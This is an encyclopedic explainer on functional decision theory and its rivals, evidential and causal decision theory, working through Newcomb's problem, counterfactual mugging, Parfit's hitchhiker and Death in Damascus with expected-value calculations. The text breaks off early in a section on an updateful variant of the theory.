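# Functional decision theory and its modified versions: how they answer Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

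## Newcomb's problem and the two older theories of choice

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that tells an agent to regard a decision as the output of a procedure, and to pick the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gave the theory its standard statement and offered it as a rival to evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), which philosophers had been arguing over since the 1970s. Other writers have since modified FDT. Some versions let the agent take account of what it has seen, some have it choose a complete plan in advance, and some try to avoid the theory's most obscure part, reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical fact were false. Nearly all of the arguments about these theories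 use a few puzzles in which someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction.

### The puzzle

Newcomb's problem, the best known of them, comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes: a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent must decide whether to take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already set up the opaque box and gone away. She put the million in if she expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if she expected the agent to two-box.

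| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the payoff in the second row is $1,000 higher. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that the agent gains by taking both boxes whatever the predictor did. Yet people who take both boxes nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one nearly always leave with $1 million.

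### Expected utility, and what "if" means

Both older theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility. For each act, one lists the states the world might be in, multiplies the probability of each state by the value of what the act would yield there, and adds up (dollars stand in for value in all of these problems):

EU(act) = sum over states of P(state if act) × U(act and state)

The probability of a state should be allowed to vary with the act because the act can affect which state occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is a waste whether he passes his exam or fails it, and so doesn't study. His reasoning is also a dominance argument, and a terrible one, because studying raises his chance of passing.

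But one event can make another more probable without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss because the first result is evidence of the coin's bias, even though it has no effect on the second toss. So "the probability of the state if I do this" can refer either to what the act is evidence for or to what it influences, and each of the two older theories uses one of these readings.

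EDT, which Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, uses the ordinary conditional probability of a state given that the agent has done the act. The best act is the one the agent would most like to learn they had done. CDT counts only what the act causes. Robert Stalnaker suggested the idea in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a worked-out version in 1978. They proposed using the probability of statements such as "if I were to take one box, the million would be there". Since taking a box now cannot change what the predictor did earlier, that probability is the same whether the statement is about taking one box or two.

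### Conditioning and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that makes the difference exact. One draws a graph in which every arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For Newcomb's problem a small one is enough:

```
disposition --> prediction --> opaque box
     |                             |
     v                             v
    act ----------------------> payoff
```

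The agent's disposition, meaning whatever about her determines how she chooses, influences both her act and the prediction made by a predictor who has studied her. The act itself does not cause the prediction.

Conditioning on an act means treating it as evidence. If the agent takes one box, she probably has a disposition to take one box, so the predictor probably expected her to do so, and the opaque box is probably full. The inference runs backward from the act to the disposition that caused it, then forward from the disposition to the prediction and the contents of the box.

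To intervene on an act is to imagine somebody reaching into the graph and setting it from outside. Pearl's "do" operator cuts every arrow that points into the act, fixes the act's value, and recalculates only what lies downstream. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, define the operation through the way a graph breaks up a joint probability. Each variable contributes one factor, its probability given its direct causes:

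P(disposition) × P(act | disposition) × P(prediction | disposition) × P(box | prediction) × P(payoff | act, box)

The intervention do(act = one box) deletes the second factor and sets the act to "one box" in the last. This changes nothing that affects the contents of the box, so P(full | do(act)) equals P(full) for either act.

MacDermott and colleagues explain that an act's expected utility under EDT can be estimated by observing similar agents who face the same choice and recording what they do and what they get. Estimating it under CDT takes something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns the acts by lot and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. One-boxers end up rich in the observational study, but in the trial they find the million no more often than two-boxers do.

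With U for utility and x for whatever the agent has observed, the rules are:

- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | act = a, observation = x].
- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(act = a), observation = x].

Both rules condition on the observation. They differ only in how they treat the act.

### The two answers to Newcomb's problem

An EDT agent conditions, and so the chance of a full box is 99% if she takes one box and 1% if she takes two:

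- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (At one point Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum. That is a slip, and their later calculation has the right figure.)

A CDT agent intervenes. Call the chance of a full box p. It is the same p on both lines:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

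Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p, so the agent doesn't need to know p. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she leaves the opaque box empty, and the CDT agent typically gets only $1,000.

The predictor doesn't need to be 99% accurate for the two theories to disagree, only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated the threshold. If the predictor is right with probability r about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when r × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, that is, when r is above 0.5005.

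Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer, but answer that the problem rewards irrational people. They argue that a one-boxer who finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. On their view, this reasoning holds even if the predictor is infallible, and Lewis would take the extra $1,000 however reliable the predictor was.

Some evidential theorists also take both boxes. Ellery Eells argued, in what is called the "tickle defence", that whatever allows the predictor to foresee a rational agent's choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. If she already knows her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that this defence succeeds more widely than critics had thought, and that the two theories conflict only where an agent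 expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices. In the dispute over FDT, "EDT" normally means the plain version, which one-boxes.

### A problem that goes against EDT

Judged by how rich its agents get, EDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem but worse in the smoking lesion problem, which comes from Brian Skyrms. In this problem's imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

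Gibbard and Harper noticed that this problem has the same graph as Newcomb's, with the lesion in place of the disposition and the cancer in place of the prediction. If smokers and only smokers have the lesion, EDT's expected values are also the same, at $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. The EDT agent therefore gives up the pleasure of smoking to avoid a sign of cancer, although giving it up does nothing for her health. The CDT agent smokes, and most people think that is the right choice. But neither older theory recommends both smoking here and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as FDT's defenders say their theory does.

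Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the smoking example is shaky. An agent who knows how much she wants a cigarette can use the tickle defence, and in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation. They advise philosophers to drop the problem and offer a cleaner one. An agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. She then concludes that if she takes the $100, a ray has probably struck her and she needs the check-up. If she follows EDT, she therefore takes the $1, and her belief that she almost always does so remains true.

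### The twin

In the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect, and neither can affect what the other does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

These are the payoffs in the Newcomb table, and Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. One good way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch, and the twin is such a replica. "I get my million if the predictor expects me to leave the thousand" becomes "I get my million if my twin leaves the thousand", and in both cases the agent's choice has no causal effect on whether they get the million. This also answers the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too fanciful to matter.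 A reliability of 0.5005 is enough, so the replica can be a poor one, such as another person who thinks a little like the agent, and Lewis called prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life".

### Two problems that go against both

In transparent Newcomb, a variant due to Gary Drescher, both boxes are clear. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind if he saw both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

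Here both theories recommend taking both boxes. The EDT agent can already see the million, so conditioning on her act gives her no further evidence about it, and she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 just as the CDT agent does. The predictor can foresee this, so both agents almost always find the second box empty.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safe in the city, she gains nothing by paying, and both theories tell her to keep the money. An agent who knows this about herself can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her behind.

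Many people would pay the driver yet take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since death in a desert is vivid and refusing to pay a rescuer feels immoral. The arithmetic supports their view that the problems are alike, because the better policy is worth $979,010 more in both. An agent sure to pay the driver can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and one sure to refuse can expect to lose $990,000. In transparent Newcomb, an agent who would leave the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes, but take it if the second box were empty, can expect $990,010, and one who would take both regardless can expect $11,000.

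That is roughly what a follower of either theory should be willing to pay, beforehand, for a device that forced her to leave the $1,000 or to pay the driver. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, so as not to see whether the box was full. It looks bad for a theory of rational choice that its followers, given notice, would spend most of a million dollars to stop themselves from obeying it. For CDT the trouble starts with the original Newcomb problem, where its followers would gladly bind themselves to one box, provided they could do so before the prediction. (They would decline to bind themselves not to smoke, since that prevents no cancer.)

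Some causal theorists accept all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational, because preparing for a problem and acting within it should be evaluated separately. This reply is consistent, but it leaves a rational agent dependent on advance warning and a way to commit herself to one-boxing.

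### Policies

What such an agent wants to fix in advance is a policy: a complete rule that says what to do for every observation one might make. Transparent Newcomb has two possible observations and two acts, which makes four policies. Their expected values, reckoned before the agent looks and with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, are:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
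|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

An agent choosing among policies would pick the first row. An agent who sees a full box before choosing an act gets $1,000 more by departing from that policy. The recommended choice depends on whether one ranks policies before the observation or ranks acts after it.

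The two standpoints conflict most sharply in counterfactual mugging. In the version in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfectly honest predictor called Omega tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. The offer will not be repeated, and she learns of it only after the toss, too late to commit herself to paying. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has had her ride by the time she pays, the agent has received nothing when Omega asks for the $100, and she could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had come up heads.

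## Functional decision theory in its standard form

A CDT or EDT agent who knew she would face the transparent boxes or Omega's coin toss would want to commit in advance to a choice that she would otherwise reject when the time came. FDT's inventors wanted a decision rule that makes this commitment unnecessary. An agent who follows FDT leaves the $1,000, pays the driver and gives Omega the $100, even without advance notice or anything forcing her to. The theory reached its standard form in 2017, after about eight years of work, much of it on an internet forum.

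### From timeless to functional

By August 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky had for some time been mentioning a "timeless decision theory" (TDT) on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, without publishing it. Rather than wait for it, another member, Wei Dai, wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which combined ideas then circulating on the forum with some of his own. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a computer program with source code S. The program receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. If S returns Y on input X, any other program that calls S with that input also gets Y, as does any program that calls a logically equivalent routine with the same input. If the physical universe is itself something like a program that contains S, the choice of Y makes a difference wherever anything computes S on X.

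Dai's agent returns the output Y with the highest expected utility over all the programs it cares about, without first discarding those that its observations rule out. The procedure has no explicit step of updating on evidence, and it came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT).

Yudkowsky replied within days with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which sums up his theory in one instruction: choose as though you control the output of the abstract computation you implement, and with it the output of every copy and simulation of that computation. His book-length *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) argues that an agent following timeless decision theory (TDT) takes one box in Newcomb's problem, makes the same choice as a CDT agent in problems like the smoking lesion, and cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. TDT keeps more of CDT than Dai's theory does. Its agent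 draws a causal graph, adds nodes for the results of computations, and intervenes on one of those nodes. The agent also conditions on what it knows about the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky granted in 2009 that Nesov and Dai, by going updateless, might have solved a problem that TDT left open.

FDT combines TDT's graph with UDT's treatment of observations. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe it as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and they credit the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier with related ideas. Their paper and the longer one by Yudkowsky and Soares grew out of the same drafts. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, explains that *Cheating Death in Damascus* consists of material cut from early versions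 of the longer paper. It also accounts for the name. The theory treats an agent as something that implements a function, from goals and observations to actions. (An agent who randomises fits this description too, if one of her inputs is a random number.)

### Two calculators

Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, illustrate why Yudkowsky puts computations into a causal graph. Suppose both are set to multiply 123 by 456, and you know the exact physical state in which each starts. By the usual rules for causal graphs, learning what the Mars calculator shows should not change what you expect on Venus, because you have already taken every common cause into account. Yet if you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will expect 56,088 on Venus too. You knew exactly how both machines started, but you didn't know what 123 × 456 is. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product,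 with an arrow to each display. The node behaves like an ordinary cause even when the hardware is unreliable. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, you conclude that the third is wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048. Both will show 7,336 even if they share no history, with one built by humans and the other by aliens. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her writing depends on its output both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the output had been different. A coincidental match does not create subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo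 both happen to be pink. Swapping the Paris calculator for a green one would do nothing to the colour of its counterpart in Tokyo.

A competent predictor works out what the agent will do from a model of the agent, which may be in her head, in notes or in a simulation. The agent and the model are therefore like two calculators computing the same function. If the model is imperfect, the link between them is weaker but still exists, as it would between calculators that sometimes make errors. An arterial lesion, by contrast, does not compute what the agent will choose. FDT's claim that one can consistently take one box and smoke rests on this difference.

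### The equation

The rule itself is equation (4) in the paper:

FDT(P, G, x) := argmax over a in A of E( V | do( FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a ) )

- x is the agent's observation.
- A is the set of actions open to her, and a is any one of them.
- P is her probability distribution over the variables in her model of the world. These include the results of mathematical functions, so there may be a variable for 6,288 + 1,048, with most of its probability on 7,336.
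- G is a graph of what depends on what. Some arrows are causal, and others run from a function's output to whatever computes that function.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value.
- do is Pearl's intervention operator.
- FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲), with the underlining, is the name of a variable in the agent's model. It stands for whatever the FDT procedure outputs when given P, G and x.
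- argmax means: return the action for which the expected value is highest.

The same expression appears on both sides, once as the answer and once, underlined, as a variable inside the question. This isn't circular, because the agent can have a name for the result of her calculation before she knows the result, just as one can write "123 × 456" before multiplying. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can contain and manipulate accurate descriptions of themselves.

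Writing F(x) for the underlined variable, one can set the rule beside CDT's:

- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[ V | do(act = a), observation = x ].
- FDT: choose the act a with the highest E[ V | do(F(x) = a) ].

FDT differs from CDT in what the agent intervenes on, a difference Soares and Levinstein summarize as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." A CDT agent imagines changing her physical act, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision function, which changes the act and everything else that depends on that output.

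FDT also differs from CDT in how the agent uses her observation. CDT conditions on the observation x, which removes the worlds in which the agent sees something else from the calculation. FDT instead treats x as an input to the function F. If the agent sees y instead of x, she intervenes on F(y) rather than F(x) and leaves P unchanged, so she continues to count the worlds in which she would have seen something else. She still responds to evidence, since F(x) and F(y) may be different acts.

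In ordinary life, choosing without updating makes no difference. If F(x), the agent's response to observation x, affects only worlds where she sees x and doesn't change how likely those worlds are, then all other worlds contribute the same amount to every option and cancel out. She therefore chooses exactly as she would have if she had conditioned on x. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores points for accuracy. Without ever updating, it does best by giving the proportion of red balls among those that remain, which is also the probability given by Bayes' theorem. The two approaches diverge only when the agent's response to x matters in worlds where she doesn't see x, or changes her chance of seeing it, and predictors can cause both.

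### Newcomb's problem, the twin and the lesion

For Newcomb's problem an FDT agent uses the graph that a CDT agent uses, with her decision function in place of her disposition. There is nothing to observe, so F needs no argument:

```
 F ----> prediction ----> opaque box
 |                            |
 v                            v
act ---------------------> payoff
```

An FDT agent sets F and follows both arrows out of it, whereas a CDT agent cuts the arrow from F to the act. If the FDT agent sets F to "one box", she takes one box and the opaque box is full with probability 99%, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If she sets it to "two boxes", the probability of a full box falls to 1% and her expected payoff is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but she calculates them by intervening on F.

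Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the objection that, once the agent has reasoned this way, she is 99% sure that the million is there and so should take both boxes. She doesn't, because she can evaluate taking both only by imagining her function returning "two boxes", and when she imagines that, she also imagines the predictor having foreseen it. She refuses to imagine her choice changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same, which doesn't require a signal to travel back in time.

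In the twin's dilemma, F has one arrow to the agent's act and another to her twin's. Setting F to "cooperate" yields $1,000,000, and setting it to "defect" yields $1,000. FDT doesn't consider outcomes in which the twins act differently. The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose ten people must each decide whether to spend $1,000 on getting to a voting booth, and a voter collects $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT and know it, nobody votes unless they were already convinced that the others would. If they all follow FDT, each treats the ten decisions as one and votes. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same argument to someone who would love to be fit but hates going to the gym. If she skips the gym today and next week's decision is just like today's, she can expect to skip it next week too.

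The smoking lesion needs a different graph, because no arrow runs from the agent's function to the cancer. There is a complication. The lesion makes people like smoking, so it changes what the agent wants, and hence which function she runs. Yudkowsky and Soares give her one function if she has the lesion and another if she lacks it and would rather not smoke. She can't tell which one she is running. Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and r her probability that the function for people without it would tell them to smoke. For an agent who does have the lesion, equation (4) gives:

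- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + r × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + r × $1,000)

Escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000, so the $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of escaping it and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance. Her choice doesn't affect p, and smoking is better by p × $1,000, so she smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares want philosophers to abandon the smoking lesion, so their case against EDT rests more on XOR blackmail, a problem Soares devised with Benja Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent who receives it pays, because paying is proof that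 she has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't help her, since she would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly.

If t is the chance of termites, an FDT agent who sets F(letter) to "pay" expects to lose t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", she expects to lose t × $1,000,000. The prediction depends on her function, so being willing to pay affects whether she gets the letter, but it doesn't affect whether she has termites. She therefore refuses, which lowers her expected loss by (1 − t) × $1,000. A CDT agent also refuses, so this case favours FDT over EDT but not over CDT.

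### Transparent Newcomb

When both boxes are clear, the agent has two outputs of her decision function to consider: F(full), what she does on seeing the million, and F(empty), what she does on seeing an empty box. The predictor predicts only F(full). His prediction determines whether the box is full, and therefore what the agent sees and which of the two outputs she acts on.

If she sees the million, she intervenes on F(full) but still counts the worlds in which the box is empty. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that the box was empty.

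- F(full) = one box: 99% of the time the predictor is right, and she gets $1,000,000. In the other 1% she finds an empty box and gets $1,000 with probability q. Total: $990,000 + $10q.
- F(full) = two boxes: 1% of the time the predictor is wrong, and she gets $1,001,000. In the other 99% she finds an empty box and again gets $1,000 with probability q. Total: $10,010 + $990q.

She takes one box whatever q is. The right value of q is 1, because the predictor didn't consider what she would do when facing an empty box, so she gains $1,000 and loses nothing by taking it in that case. With q at 1, the totals are $990,010 and $11,000, the same as for the corresponding policies.

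The paper has two misprints here. The second total should begin with $10,010, but the paper has "$110,00". The more important misprint is in the expression for the agent's choice, which includes the condition "OBS = full" although equation (4) does not. Taken literally, that condition would reverse the answer, because among the worlds where she sees a full box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares include the empty-box worlds in the calculation that follows, so the condition is a mistake.

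The result is still strange, because the agent can see the million dollars and yet imagines that it probably wouldn't be there if she took both boxes. The same reasoning leads her to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

She also refuses to pay blackmailers who can predict her. In one of the paper's problems, a blackmailer has a program that will publish something that damages both of them, at a cost of $1,000,000 each, unless the agent wires her $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay up once the program is running, and so they make good targets. An FDT agent who sets F(blackmail) to "refuse" expects almost never to hear from the blackmailer. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses, even with the letter in her hand and the mistake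 plain to see. Above an error rate of 0.1% she pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as an example of a rate at which she would pay, but at that rate refusing costs only $110. The authors must have meant 0.11%.)

### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging is not among the nine numbered dilemmas in the paper, but equation (4) gives a definite answer to it. The coin came up tails and Omega is asking for $100, so the agent intervenes on F(tails). That output determines whether she pays if the coin lands tails. It also determines what Omega predicts, and therefore what she receives if the coin lands heads. The output has no effect on the coin, and she does not condition on having seen tails, so heads keeps its probability of one half. Setting F(tails) to "pay" is therefore still worth $4,950, as it was before the toss, against $0 for "refuse", so she pays. If Omega is imperfect and predicts correctly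 with probability r whether she would pay or refuse, paying is better as long as r is above 0.505.

Nesov posed counterfactual mugging in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, and five months later Dai made it the first example of his theory. He wrote it as a short program that calls the agent's code once to determine whether it pays and once, inside Omega's prediction, to determine whether it would have paid. Dai's version swaps the sides of the coin and starts the agent with $100. With a perfect predictor, paying therefore yields $5,050 on average and refusing yields $100, again a difference of $4,950.

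The answer depends on how FDT treats observations. If the agent conditioned on tails, she would compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and she would refuse to pay even if she intervened on the function's output.

### Death in Damascus

Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for half a century, so it can't settle much by itself. Soares and Levinstein looked for cases where CDT goes wrong in a way its defenders would find harder to accept. They started from one that Gibbard and Harper made famous. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Yesterday, Death perfectly predicted where the man would be and wrote the place in an appointment book. The man can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. He values his life at $1,000 and survives only if he and Death end up in different cities.

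An FDT agent notices that her decision function determines both where she goes and what is in the book. She dies whether she stays or flees, but fleeing also costs her a dollar, so she stays.

A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, so she cannot settle on a choice. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, then she is 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 to her and fleeing $899. But once she leans towards fleeing, she has reason to think that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying looks better. James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, has the agent keep revising her beliefs until the two options are equally attractive. At that point she is 50.05% confident that she will stay, and each option seems to be worth $499.50, although she knows that she will die either way. If she then chooses at random, with probabilities that match her beliefs, she will flee to Aleppo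 almost half the time, paying $1 and still dying.

A variant by Arif Ahmed makes the problem worse. Fleeing is now free, and someone offers to sell the agent, for $1, a random coin that even Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide gives her a 50% chance of living, and without it she is certain to die. But a CDT agent who treats Death's location as independent of her choice calculates that going to at least one of the two cities is worth $500, while using the coin is worth $499 after its price, so she declines the coin and dies. An FDT agent calculates that using the coin is worth $499 and going without it is worth nothing, so she buys it.

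This seems to be the most damaging of the three cases, because few people would turn down the coin. But Soares and Levinstein concede that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they add a case that is a problem for every standard version. In this case, the agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death meets her there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

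| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing Olympus pays less than either alternative in every column, so CDT forbids it. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so only the outcomes on the diagonal can occur. The best of these is $500 on Olympus, so an FDT agent climbs.

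Changing the case so that it counts against every version of CDT also makes it look a lot like Newcomb's problem. The agent on Olympus would have been $500 better off in Damascus, given where Death actually was, just as the one-boxer would have been $1,000 better off with both boxes. Somebody who accepts the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to give it up here. EDT also gets both the coin case and the Olympus case right, so these cases count only against CDT. The paper relies on XOR blackmail to rule out EDT.

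### The arguments for the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT with its verdicts on particular cases and with three general arguments. They make all three in connection with transparent Newcomb, where FDT's answer is least popular.

One argument concerns precommitment. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it would be rational to bind oneself to an act beforehand, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding oneself takes foresight and often money. They add that a correct theory of choice should recommend its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would abandon CDT for problems whose predictions had not yet been made, but keep it for those whose predictions had. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares think it disqualifies CDT as an account of rationality, and as far as they know FDT has no such flaw. But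 their argument depends on the step from "bind yourself" to "act as if bound", and causal theorists who evaluate preparing for a problem separately from acting within it reject that step.

Another argument for FDT concerns information. Economists generally hold that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something, since she can always ignore it. An EDT agent would buy a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, but an FDT agent has no use for one, because when she sees the million she makes the choice she would have decided on in advance. This counts against EDT. It is less clear that it counts against CDT here, since a CDT agent would take both boxes with or without a blindfold and so would gain nothing by wearing one.

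Yudkowsky and Soares think that both of these arguments draw their force from the argument from utility, which is that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. They argue that anyone, whatever their own theory, should be glad to hear that a daughter they love follows FDT. It would be odd, they suggest, if parents had reason to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. They limit the claim to "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand, not on which theory led her to do it. They have no formal definition of fairness, and it is disputed whether decision theories should be judged by how much utility their followers get. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational even though most people who do so leave with $1,000.

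Many philosophers consider the argument from dominance decisive for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the argument assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives. It changes the act while holding the prediction fixed, so it changes what the agent does without changing what her decision function returns. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336.

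Any way of imagining alternatives yields its own notion of dominance. If one holds fixed the link between function and prediction, switching from one box to two loses $979,000 in expectation. If one conditions on the act, as EDT does, refraining "dominates" smoking in the lesion problem. So dominance can't be a neutral test, which seems right. A causal theorist could answer that it is easy to imagine the calculator showing 3,159, because calculators break, but she would then be weighing her options by imagining herself malfunctioning, which is a peculiar way to decide. This point about dominance removes an independent argument for CDT, but it doesn't by itself show that FDT's way of imagining alternatives is correct.

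### The missing graph

Equation (4) takes the graph G as given. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the arrows that run from a function's output to the things that depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure it can be solved satisfactorily within Pearl's framework.

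The difficulty is that a function has only one output for a given input. If the agent's function in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" is supposing something as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 being 3,159, and the theory needs an account of what would follow from that. The paper considers having the agent ask instead what would happen if she used a different function, but this doesn't avoid the problem. The predictor is predicting her actual function, so she would have to imagine him predicting as though that function behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

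Proponents of functional decision theory regard reasoning about logically impossible suppositions as a technical problem. They point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction, and that people are fairly good at noticing when somebody is predicting them. They also argue that causal decision theory faces a similar problem in a deterministic world, where an agent can perform only one act but must still compare several. Critics doubt that there is a definite answer to what would follow from an impossible supposition.

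Real predictors raise a further problem because they seldom run an exact copy of anybody. Soares and Levinstein admit that FDT needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for one to vary with the other, and that no full account exists. Most of the standard puzzles make it obvious which arrows to draw in the graph, but some don't. In one of Andy Egan's cases, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Soares and Levinstein draw an arrow from her decision function to her being a psychopath, because they take psychopaths to be just people who would do such things, and so she doesn't press the button. They allow that psychopathy could also be modeled as a condition that partly controls what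 she does, like the lesion. On that graph, pressing the button would make no difference to whether she is a psychopath, and FDT's equation doesn't determine which graph she should use.

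## A version that updates on what the agent sees

A standard FDT agent doesn't condition on what she has observed. She therefore leaves $1,000 behind even when she can see the million beside it, and she pays Omega $100 after losing a coin toss. Someone who finds these choices absurd but likes FDT's answers to Newcomb's problem and the twin case might hope to keep FDT's way of intervening and return to ordinary updating. MacDermott and colleagues wrote down a formula for this combination and called it updateful FDT. They included it to fill a gap in their classification of decision theories, without advocating it, and gave it only a few sentences.

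### A node for the rule

A graph of Newcomb's problem must include something that connects the agent's act with the prediction, such as the "disposition" in the graph for CDT. A mechanised causal graph supplies this connection systematically, by giving every ordinary variable a parent of its own, called its mechanism. The mechanism sets the probability of each of the variable's values, given its other causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem the rule is either "take one box" or "take both", but if the agent sees something before deciding, the rule lists a response to each thing she might see.

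```
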